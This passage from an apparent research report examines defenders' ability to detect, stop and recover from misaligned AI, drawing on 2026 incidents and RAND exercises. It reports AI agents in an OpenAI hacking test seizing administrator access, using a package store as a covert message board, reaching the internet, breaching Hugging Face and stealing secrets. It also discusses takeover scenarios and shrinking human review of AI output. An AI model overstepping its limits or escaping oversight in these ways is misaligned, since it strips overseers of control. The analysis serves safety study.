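Wijk and colleagues also had too much material to read. They had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". They used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits that OpenAI supplied for running its models. Defenders who need AI to read the evidence can do little of this step themselves, though a later check by hand could catch some of the errors.

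In a national emergency, attribution would matter even more. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four tabletop exercises that the research organisation RAND ran over two months from spring 2025. In each two-hour exercise, 11 to 14 people played senior members of the US National Security Council. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world.

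The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China had attacked, but wanted China's help in locking down networks as fast as possible if the culprit was a rogue AI. A president who wrongly blamed China in the first week might have antagonised the country whose help was most urgently needed in the second. The players did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, so defenders could start on them before identifying the culprit. These included isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

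### Deciding to act

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders noticed unusual activity and correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run. They knew agents were using the package store as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary, and two weeks later agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI had a second opportunity to respond on 5 July. The volume of agent activity had crashed the package store late the day before, and responders investigating the crash found that agents had made themselves administrators. This time the company took the store offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had used. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and within minutes of midnight an agent was on the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described a failure to act on several such warning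 signs, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasized gaps in monitoring and governance.

The June decision looks worse in hindsight than it was, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack things, and staff who investigate many alerts must dismiss most of them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts led to nothing. Still, an administrator-level takeover is a clear warning sign, and the company resumed testing two days after finding one.

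OpenAI has since changed what happens when responders are unsure whether an alert is real. In June, the test continued unless someone made a case for stopping it. The company now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert, and it plans to decide in advance who may pause work or isolate a system.

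OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may well be right, but OpenAI designed the monitoring after studying this incident, so the estimate is weak evidence of how the monitoring would perform in the next one.

A 30-minute rule suits a test that can be interrupted with little harm, but the players in RAND's exercises faced decisions about transport and power without knowing what side effects their emergency measures would have. They wanted a detailed plan written before any crisis, and they thought the United States had neither thought such a plan through nor built the means to carry it out.

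Experts do not expect legislators to help much. The 24 US specialists surveyed for RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* were pessimistic about most of the 11 kinds of legal and policy measure they rated, and became more so over three rounds in January and February 2025. The survey took place well before the 2026 incidents, which may have changed some minds.

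### Stopping the system

OpenAI's staff were able to stop ExploitGym once they decided to on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and they began ending the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents stole the 956 secrets, took control of an underlying server and created a new administrator account. By the next day OpenAI had blocked the test from starting anywhere. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the model family mainly responsible, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down one more version still running. OpenAI therefore took ten days to find every running version of a model on machines it controlled.

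Part of the attack on Hugging Face ended without anyone stopping it. Wijk and colleagues found that activity declined after many agents' runs finished early on 12 July, but they do not know why so many finished then. Hugging Face's staff cut off the remaining activity the next day. They would have faced a larger attack if the runs had gone on longer.

Developers then interrupted much bigger projects. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

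The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced it was pausing all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when confident of additional safeguards. Reuters later reported that the company had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

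These pauses are good evidence that in 2026 the leading developers could still switch off their most capable models and were willing to do so at some commercial cost. But the models were on the developers' own machines, and most of the paused work was training and testing, which outsiders do not rely on day to day. Nobody has tried switching off an AI that runs hospitals or payments, and doing so would be far more disruptive.

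Stopping an AI is harder once it has spread to other people's machines. In all four of RAND's exercises, players wanted to shut down infected robots, vehicles and control systems, but they judged the US government's ability to do this to be poor. They did not know which systems were in use or which were most vulnerable. They would also have needed the cooperation of many companies, some abroad. Some players thought that off switches would work only if manufacturers had built them physically into the machines. To decide which infrastructure to unplug first, the best players could do was start from the government's standard list of critical sectors.

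*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. Governments could damage electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, shut down the global internet, or deploy specialised AI tools against the rogue system. According to Deep News' summary of the results, *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none of these options is reliable, and all carry great uncertainty and the risk of catastrophic side effects. The study is a preliminary analysis on paper, and it concerns the stage after every less drastic way of stopping the AI has failed.

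RAND's exercises have a similar limitation. In the scenario, the agents had already spread through the world's infrastructure, so the players' view that an effective response might be nearly impossible partly reflected that premise. The players also complained that nobody has a list of the machines to switch off, which is a more useful finding because it does not depend on the scenario.

### Keeping services going, and repairing the damage

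The 2026 incidents hardly tested whether defenders could keep essential services running. OpenAI reported no effect on its products, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. No government had to ration food or run hospitals manually, so these cases do not show how long a society could last without an AI it relied on.

RAND's players expected to need backup systems for finance, food and health care. In one exercise, they noted that the AI would probably have compromised much of the telephone and internet network, so officials could not rely on that network to coordinate a response. Losing communications would also disrupt the earlier steps, because people could not compare evidence as OpenAI and Hugging Face did.

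A more hopeful RAND paper proposes designing safeguards that would protect US infrastructure from attack even by a superintelligent AI. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* supports the idea and notes that it would also help against human misuse of AI. If it worked, defenders would have much less work to do to keep infrastructure running or repair it. But it is still a research proposal, and Hugging Face's systems had defenses too.

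Hugging Face's repairs seem to have gone well. It closed the vulnerabilities the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI's first repair failed. It brought a rebuilt package store online early on 6 July, but less than two days later agents were using it to reach the internet through a different flaw.

On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in unprotected parts of the store, and used them to regain administrator access. Defenders therefore have to find everything an AI has left behind, because another AI may find it first. Some of the July agents had also been trained during the weeks when the earlier message board was open, and may have learned then to look for one. If so, replacing the software would not have removed the cause.

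### The weakest step

In the cases with real dates, the weakest step was the decision to act, and each time people put off a decision, the later steps became harder. OpenAI's staff had most of the relevant facts on 27 June, when stopping the agents would have meant ending one test run. By 13 July another company had to expel hundreds of agents from its servers, and by late July OpenAI was searching its systems for surviving versions of the model.

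Stopping an AI that had already spread across the world would probably be harder than any decision OpenAI faced, but the evidence for this comes from role-playing exercises and a desk study. Defenders who decide early may never have to try it.

The failure in June suggests that the defenders' capacity to respond was low to begin with. It is not evidence that dependence on AI has weakened them, because people made that decision and OpenAI does not attribute it to lost skills or to reliance on an AI's advice. Defenders who start with so little capacity can lose after very little dependence on AI, or after a small improvement in the AI.

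## When does switching AI off become too costly?

OpenAI could stop its hacking test without interrupting anyone's water supply or wages. The operator of an AI that runs water pumps or payments might know which machines it runs on and have the right to unplug them, but still leave it on because shutting it down would interrupt those services.

It can be reasonable to leave on an AI that might be misaligned. Suppose the AI would do 1,000 units of harm if it were misaligned and left on. If switching it off does 10 units of harm, the operator should do so once the chance of misalignment passes 1 per cent. If switching it off does 300 units, the chance has to pass 30 per cent. In general, the chance has to be greater than C/H, where C is the harm from switching off and H is the harm from leaving a misaligned system on. The operator can no longer justify switching the AI off when C/H is higher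 than any chance of misalignment the evidence can support, which can happen well before C is as large as H.

The people who decide whether to switch AI off also bear a larger share of the harm from a false alarm than of the harm from a takeover. A manager who cuts off a town's water because of a false alarm will probably lose his job, while most of the harm from a takeover would fall on other people. He is therefore likely to wait for stronger evidence than the public would want him to.

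C is roughly the harm per day without the AI, multiplied by the number of days until a fallback works. Dependence can increase both numbers.

### Four steps to dependence

In a hypothetical town, the water company employs 12 people to set its pumps and valves. It buys an AI that recommends settings, and the operators check each recommendation before using it. If the AI stops, they go back to choosing the settings themselves, and the electricity bill goes up a little.

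After the AI has given good recommendations for two years, the company lets it set the pumps directly. The company does not replace operators who leave, and soon only four remain. Nobody turns the hand valves any more, so some seize up.

Then other people start to rely on the AI's speed. The AI corrects the pressure every few seconds, so the company sells a reservoir it had needed only because human operators reacted slowly. A factory and a housing estate connect to the same pipes. Finally, the company closes the old control room, which costs money to heat and which nobody has used for years.

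| The company's situation | Days until people can run the system | Harm per day without AI | Harm from switching off | Chance of misalignment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises 12 operators | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Four operators left, valves neglected | 5 | 10 | 50 | 5% |
| Reservoir sold, new customers connected | 15 | 20 | 300 | 30% |
| Control room closed | 60 | 20 | 1,200 | over 100% |

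In the last row, no evidence would be enough to justify switching the AI off, because even a manager who was certain that it was misaligned would do less harm by leaving it on, at least until someone had built a new control room. These numbers are made up, and real harm would not grow in a straight line, since a day without water is a nuisance and a week without it is an emergency. A town that cannot go without water until its fallback works cannot realistically switch the AI off.

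Each of the company's decisions was sensible at the time. The company could see the savings in its accounts every month, but it would not see the cost until someone needed to switch the AI off.

The sale of the reservoir is the easiest step to overlook because it does not seem to be about AI. Before the sale, the company could have undone most of its dependence on AI by hiring eight operators and greasing the valves. Afterwards, even 12 excellent operators could not keep the pressure steady, because people cannot react fast enough to run the pipes without the reservoir.

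Some farms are already partway through this process without any advanced AI. Manheim points out in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that farmers used to manage supplies and orders on paper. A dairy farm that now uses software on remote servers might lose its inventory and order history if the servers fail, and be unable to feed its cows. A corn farm might lose control of its irrigation.

He also gives a model of why relying on more things makes a system fragile. If a system needs all of its N parts, and part i fails with probability Fᵢ, then the chance that the system fails is 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N). For example, a farm that needs three things, each with a 2 per cent chance of failing in a year, has about a 6 per cent chance of stopping that year. If it needs ten such things, the chance is about 18 per cent.

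The model assumes that parts fail independently, so it underestimates the risk to farms that share a supplier. An old-fashioned farmer with a broken plough could borrow a neighbour's, but neighbours who use the same servers lose them at the same time. The model also overestimates the risk to systems with spare parts. Manheim accepts that computer networks are robust because engineers designed them to survive failures, and he does not think the risk to farms is critical yet. But he argues that planned resilience covers the faults the planners expected. Engineers usually plan for a server that stops working, so their plans may not cover one that keeps running but works against its owner's interests.

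### Three accounts of a useless off switch

Sienicki and Sienicki describe how an organisation may keep its legal authority over an AI and its physical access to the machines, yet find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They think the test is whether people could actually take the work back from the AI, since a right to do so may exist only on paper. They also warn that although an independent fallback makes switching off easier, extra copies of the dangerous system give people more to switch off.

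They do not think this outcome is inevitable. An organisation can limit the harm of switching AI off if it keeps an independent fallback, people with the right skills and a tested plan for changing over. By this reasoning, the water company could have protected itself by keeping its reservoir and its operators.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are less hopeful because, like Christiano, they expect anyone who does without AI to fall behind competitors who use it. As AI speeds up business, people need more AI to keep up, and they gradually lose the skills they would need to take charge again. Eventually nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse. They compare removing AI to shutting off the power grid, which would do a country immense harm.

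In their military example, switching AI off causes harm that a fallback cannot prevent. A government could train its officers to work without AI, but if a rival's army still had AI, the officers might lose a war they would have won with AI. C then includes the damage an enemy would do during the outage, so it stays high however good the manual procedures are.

Competition has an even larger role in the "production web", a 2021 story by the AI researcher Andrew Critch in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies buy software that can do a manager's job, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies start to trade mainly with one another, and within a few years they can operate without any human workers. They sell people many cheap goods, so lawyers struggle to show a court that the companies are harming anyone. By the time people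 realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen until people die out.

Critch tells the story three times with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow richer, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Some people ask their governments to shut the companies down. The governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who need them to survive.

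All three versions end the same way because competitive pressure drives each of them. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep walking and that person catches up. Similarly, one careful company that keeps its human staff does not change the economy's direction. He thinks people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

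These writers disagree about whether a single operator can escape. Sienicki and Sienicki think it can, if it pays for a fallback. In the production web, a company that pays for a fallback is likely to go out of business. Which of them is right probably depends on whether someone can make every competitor pay. Competing hospitals still keep diesel generators, partly because regulators require them to. Such a rule is much harder to impose on rival armies, or on countries trying to attract the same companies.

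The three accounts also assume different levels of AI capability. Critch's companies need AI that can replace managers and engineers, and Hendrycks and colleagues imagine systems that run whole departments and supply chains, so both accounts rely partly on AI becoming more capable. Sienicki and Sienicki's account would apply even to a mediocre AI, as long as nobody could do its job in time. It therefore best supports the claim that defenders can lose even if AI doesn't improve. None of the three accounts measures how fast dependence grows.

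### The Ukrainian grid in 2015

A cyberattack on Ukraine, carried out by human hackers without AI, shows how useful a manual fallback can be. On 23 December 2015, the hackers attacked three regional electricity companies within 30 minutes of one another and cut off power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. In 2021 the US government attributed the attack to Russian state hackers. US officials interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations for CISA's alert, *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*.

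The attackers had probably been inside the companies' networks for more than six months, according to E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre and a security training organisation. They got in by emailing staff infected Word and Excel files, then stole passwords that let them reach the control system. On the day of the attack, they locked operators out of their workstations and used the companies' software to open circuit breakers, which disconnected substations. E-ISAC and SANS counted at least 27 disconnected substations and suspected there were more. CyOTE (2025), a case study from a US programme on the security of industrial equipment, puts the number at over 50.

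The attackers also tried to prevent recovery. They corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even if they had regained control of their workstations. They erased files on computers and scheduled backup power supplies to disconnect. They also flooded at least one company's call centre with thousands of calls, so customers could not report outages.

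Operators had to switch to manual mode to restore power, as the law firm Hunton explains in *NERC report highlights lessons learned from Ukraine electric utility cyber attack*. In manual mode, people work the equipment at the substations instead of relying on commands from a control room. They restored power in hours, but CISA found that all three companies were still running under constraints in late February 2016, two months after the attack, with their automated controls not fully back to normal.

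A grid that could not be run manually would have had no breakers that a person could close on the spot, no crews who knew how to do it safely, and no dispatchers able to run a network they could not see on a screen. Its managers would have had to wait for new communication devices and clean computers. Nobody knows how long this would have taken, since engineers would have worked faster if people had still been without power, but the December outage would almost certainly have lasted longer than a few hours.

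Automation also helped make the attack possible. E-ISAC and SANS thought the three companies were attractive targets because their systems allowed someone to open breakers remotely at many substations. The companies could still fall back on manual control, but a more modern grid might have had the same vulnerability without that remedy.

The attack was a fairly mild test. E-ISAC and SANS rated its effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and hit a small share of customers. Crews could restore power one substation at a time while the rest of the country's grid kept working. A misaligned AI that already ran a national grid could disconnect far more places at once than crews could reach in a day.

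Equipment that runs safely on its own can also give defenders more time. In December 2025, hackers attacked Polish energy sites and damaged their control equipment. According to an official alert quoted by CyberScoop, the renewable sites kept producing electricity even though the grid operator could no longer monitor or control them as intended. The harm from losing a controller depends partly on what the machines do without instructions.

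### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026 the US military tried to remove an AI it used every day. Claude, made by Anthropic, was the only advanced AI model on the Pentagon's classified systems. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to phase out Anthropic's products within six months, a day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

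The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then gave commanders 180 days to remove the company's products from all systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Under her memo, published in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, only she could grant exemptions, and only for critical work with "no viable alternative".

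How much the order disrupted work depended on how people had been using Claude. An official said in Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) that some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in programs such as Excel. Software developers lost a coding tool they liked. Maven, the military's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, was a bigger problem because its supplier, Palantir, had built many of its prompts and workflows with Claude. One contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Some users stalled, hoping the two sides would settle.

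The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, by contrast, expected "minimal impacts" because none of its work depended on a single supplier of language models, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The company made this prediction about itself in the first week, so it may have been optimistic.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, estimated that about 90 per cent of the military's classified AI work had moved to other models by 10 September, after the deadline had passed (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that all the Maven work had moved months earlier. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude around the end of September, for research, intelligence and operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded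 in Maven. The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Claude, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline's reprint of the BBC's report. That was more than seven months after Hegseth's order and over five weeks after his deadline.

Anthropic also fought the government in court. On 27 August a judge in California ruled for the company in its challenge to broader federal restrictions, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

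This was the closest case in 2026 to an operator who can disconnect an AI but doesn't. The Pentagon had both the authority to remove Claude and access to its own computers. Davies had called the company's AI an "unacceptable supply chain risk", but the military used it throughout a war. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed how painful it can be to remove these tools once an organisation has integrated them.

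But officials may also have delayed because they never thought Claude was dangerous. The argument was about contract terms, and critics thought the government had misused a rule meant for foreign adversaries. If officials had believed that Claude was about to sabotage a missile-defence system, they might have cut it off that afternoon and put up with the disruption. In the earlier comparison, the delay could mean that C was high, or that officials' real estimate of p, the chance that the AI would do serious harm, was very low. The case shows how long an orderly replacement took, but not how quickly the Pentagon could have acted in an emergency.

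The removal was also easier than removing a misaligned AI would be. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he wanted to avoid depriving troops of important tools during a war, and Claude kept working while the military looked for substitutes. A misaligned AI might be less helpful to the people replacing it.

The substitutes were mostly other AI models. The Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. Having several suppliers protects the military if one of them fails or falls out with the government. It would protect the military much less if the models shared a flaw, and the useful fallback then would be the official with a spreadsheet.

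### Using AI and depending on it

About 22 per cent of US firms were using AI in July 2026, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier on the same Census question. This figure measures use rather than dependence, and many of those firms could stop tomorrow with little disruption.

The difference often depends on what managers do with the time AI saves. One US official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes at home with Claude what took him four hours on government computers, where the AI tools were much more limited. That is one person's impression, but it can serve as an example. An office with 12 such tasks a day needs six people working eight-hour days without the AI, but only one person working four hours with it. An office that kept all six people and gave them extra work could still complete the original 12 tasks if it lost the AI, while an office that kept only one person could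 complete two. A survey of whether offices use AI would not show this difference.

Managers can also increase AI use without immediately making their staff dependent on it. Another official told Vincent that he had banned his team from bringing him any work they had not put through AI at least once, partly to make them learn to use it. His current staff presumably still know how to do the work themselves, but new recruits who have always worked under that rule may not.

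For an AI takeover, it would be more important to know how many power, water and transport operators let AI control equipment and have nobody ready to run it without AI. The 22 per cent figure is almost no help with this, because a plumber who uses AI to write invoices counts the same as a water company that uses it to run its pumps. The known uses of Claude at the Pentagon were mostly searching, analysing and writing code. These matter a great deal in a war, but losing them would not cut off essential services such as water.

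The Pentagon, a heavy user with strong reasons to keep its AI, had built parts of Maven around one company's model. It could still replace that model in about seven months while fighting a war. If its experience is typical, most organisations in 2026 could still cope with switching off any one AI, given some notice. It is harder to say whether they could cope with switching off all of them at once, and nobody has had to try.

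## What happens to human judgement when AI does the analysis?

Defenders use analysis to notice that something is wrong and decide what to do about it. Analysis was also one of the Pentagon's main uses for Claude.

If defenders hand their analysis to AI, their judgement can fail in different ways. People who used to do the analysis may forget how, and newcomers may never learn. Even if everyone stays as skilled as before, the AI may produce more than they can check.

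Any of these would slow down the freight ministry in the earlier example. A planner who has forgotten what a normal week of deliveries looks like can fail to notice that a report is strange. If new planners never learn what a normal week looks like, the ministry may not notice the problem until the old planners have retired and there is nobody left to ask. Suppose instead that the planners are excellent and can check 50 routes a day, but the AI produces 60. After 30 days, 300 routes are waiting, so a dangerous new route would sit for six days before anyone read it. In practice the planners would probably start approving routes without reading them, and then they might never find the dangerous one.

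Decisions would also take longer. Ministers who receive a warning ask their own experts whether it is serious. Experts who don't understand the routes can only ask for more time or ask the AI.

### Forgetting how

Some of the older evidence comes from airline pilots, who may fly by hand for only 5 to 15 minutes per flight. Casner and Schooler tested airline pilots in simulators, and Park, Kim and Han (2026) use those results in *The enrichment paradox* to calibrate a mathematical model of lost skill. They report that the pilots' motor skills held up well, but that 38 per cent failed basic tests of situational awareness (knowing where the aircraft is and what it is doing). The pilots had once mastered these tasks, but a test at a single point in a career cannot show when the skill faded or how much of the fading was due to the autopilot.

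If defenders are like pilots, they will lose the ability to tell when to use an off switch before they forget how to use it.

The best-known evidence about AI comes from medicine. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that helps doctors spot them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared only examinations done without the AI, from the three months before it arrived and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so the real effect might be quite small or nearly twice the measured one.

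After the AI arrived, the centres chose at random which examinations would use it, as The Hospitalist explains, so doctors could not reserve it for hard cases. But the comparison between the months before and after its arrival was not randomised, so differences in patients or season might account for some of the drop. The drop remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, HMP Global Learning Network reports.

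Budzyń and colleagues were surprised that detection fell more at the centres that had started with higher rates. This could mean that the best doctors are no safer than the rest. It could also be chance, because a centre that does unusually well in one three-month period will tend to do less well in the next.

These doctors probably did not forget how to find adenomas. They had been doing it unaided for years, and they still did some examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues wrote of a negative effect on the doctors' "behaviour", and people who are used to a machine pointing things out may not look as hard. That would be better news for defenders, since effort can come back much faster than skill and people usually try harder in an emergency, but defenders have to notice the problem before anyone knows there is an emergency.

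The medical evidence is also mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, called that study's results a reassuring signal about the same kind of AI.

### Never learning

Experiments on learners are usually stronger, because researchers can decide at random who gets the AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews them. In one of the largest, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave about a thousand high-school students maths problems to practise on. Students with GPT-4 did 48 per cent better in practice than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later unaided exam. Another group, whose version of GPT-4 gave hints instead of solutions, did 127 per cent better in practice than students without AI and not detectably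 worse in the exam. Fan takes this as a sign that better design can prevent the loss of skill, but not as proof, because the exam might have missed a small loss.

Professionals learning something new can have the same trouble. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library new to all of them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap that Shen and Tamkin give as 17 per cent, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

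The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Debugging is also the skill people would need most to find faults in an AI's code. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, made the same point when it published the results, even though it sells coding assistants.

The programmers who learned most used AI differently from those who learned least. Seven people asked only about concepts and averaged 65 per cent on the quiz. Four had the AI write everything and averaged 39 per cent, and another four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24 per cent. These groups are tiny and people chose their own methods, so perhaps the keener programmers asked better questions. The four who had the AI write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, while the people who learned most took 22 to 24,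 so a manager who judges only by speed will prefer a method that teaches people little.

Shen and Tamkin had trouble getting participants to work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35 per cent of those who were supposed to work unaided used AI anyway. In the next, despite a stricter warning, about 25 per cent still did. These were paid online workers with little at stake, but an office that orders its staff to do some tasks without AI might have the same difficulty.

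Even a few minutes with AI can affect how people work afterwards. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested 1,222 people in three experiments. In the largest, people worked through 11 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 until the researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. The AI group solved 71 per cent of those three, and the others solved 77 per cent. The AI group also skipped more problems, 10 per cent compared with 7 per cent, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

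An earlier experiment by the same team found a bigger gap, with participants solving 57 per cent of problems after using AI and 74 per cent without it. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly in the practice stage, when the AI group could get answers from the AI, so more weak participants probably stayed in that group. Both experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and nobody earned more for a right answer. As in the Polish study, the results may reflect effort more than skill.

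Other studies found that AI helped. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that students who had learned with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without it, and that a smaller gain remained a week later. According to Fan, the students who had asked for explanations gained most, while those who had used AI to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better colonoscopies later. This is weak evidence because the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, but it concerns the same kind of work as the Polish study.

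AI can teach people or stop them from learning, and much seems to depend on whether they use it for explanations or for answers. Fan concludes that no study yet supports a claim about whole populations in either direction. Most of the experiments lasted minutes or weeks. In one of the longer ones, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the rest.

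All these experiments concern people who had a chance to learn, but some people may never get that chance because they aren't hired. Fan cites early studies in which firms that adopted AI hired fewer junior staff. A firm that keeps doing this for ten years will have plenty of experts near the end of their careers and hardly anyone to replace them, even if AI is an excellent teacher.

### More output than people can check

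Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Anthropic put its share at over 80 per cent in May 2026. These are self-reported figures from companies that sell code-writing AI, and they don't measure how much of the code a person has read.

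*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured this at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in.

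| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Each active developer was proposing 2.09 times as many changes as in early 2025. The company's target counted changes that went into the code, and by that measure output per engineer rose to 2.31 times its earlier level. The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times what it had been, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

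The number of code changes made without human review rose roughly ninefold between early 2025 and April 2026. The percentages understate this increase because the total number of changes also grew. For every 100 changes in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were about 310 changes for each of those 100, and about 99 of them had no human review. This happened even though people at the company were doing more reviews than ever.

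Yet the quality of the code did not obviously suffer. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. call these measures coarse, but they are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Maybe much of the old reviewing had caught very little, or the AI reviewers were good at catching problems.

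That is reassuring about accidents, because a broken feature annoys customers until somebody fixes it. A misaligned AI that wanted to leave itself a backdoor into the company's systems would try to write code that worked perfectly, so that nobody had a reason to undo the change. A person who read the code carefully might still ask why it was there, and so might an AI reviewer, unless it shared the first AI's aims.

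The company was unusually keen on AI and let its staff use as much of it as they wanted, so most firms have probably not gone as far. But reviewers elsewhere also seem to be paying less attention. Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organisations and compared early 2024 with the months up to June 2026. People still reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no sign of AI. But comments per thousand lines fell to 46 per cent of their early 2024 level for those changes, and to 36 per cent for changes that showed signs of AI. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since a reviewer can read closely without commenting, and AI may produce more lines that need no comment.

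Careful review of AI-generated code can also take more work per change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. But in the projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), most changes that people made with AI closed without any explicit review.

### Seeing only what the AI reports

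Reviewers at a software company can at least open the code. Defenders are worse off if the AI also writes the summaries, runs the tests and draws the charts. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that his colleagues are "rapidly increasing their dependence on the models even to perceive the world", and that he barely looks at raw code any more. Another OpenAI employee wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's newest model to read what another copy has produced. Bodkin and colleagues quote both remarks, but these are two people's impressions, and people at AI companies probably use AI more than almost anyone else.

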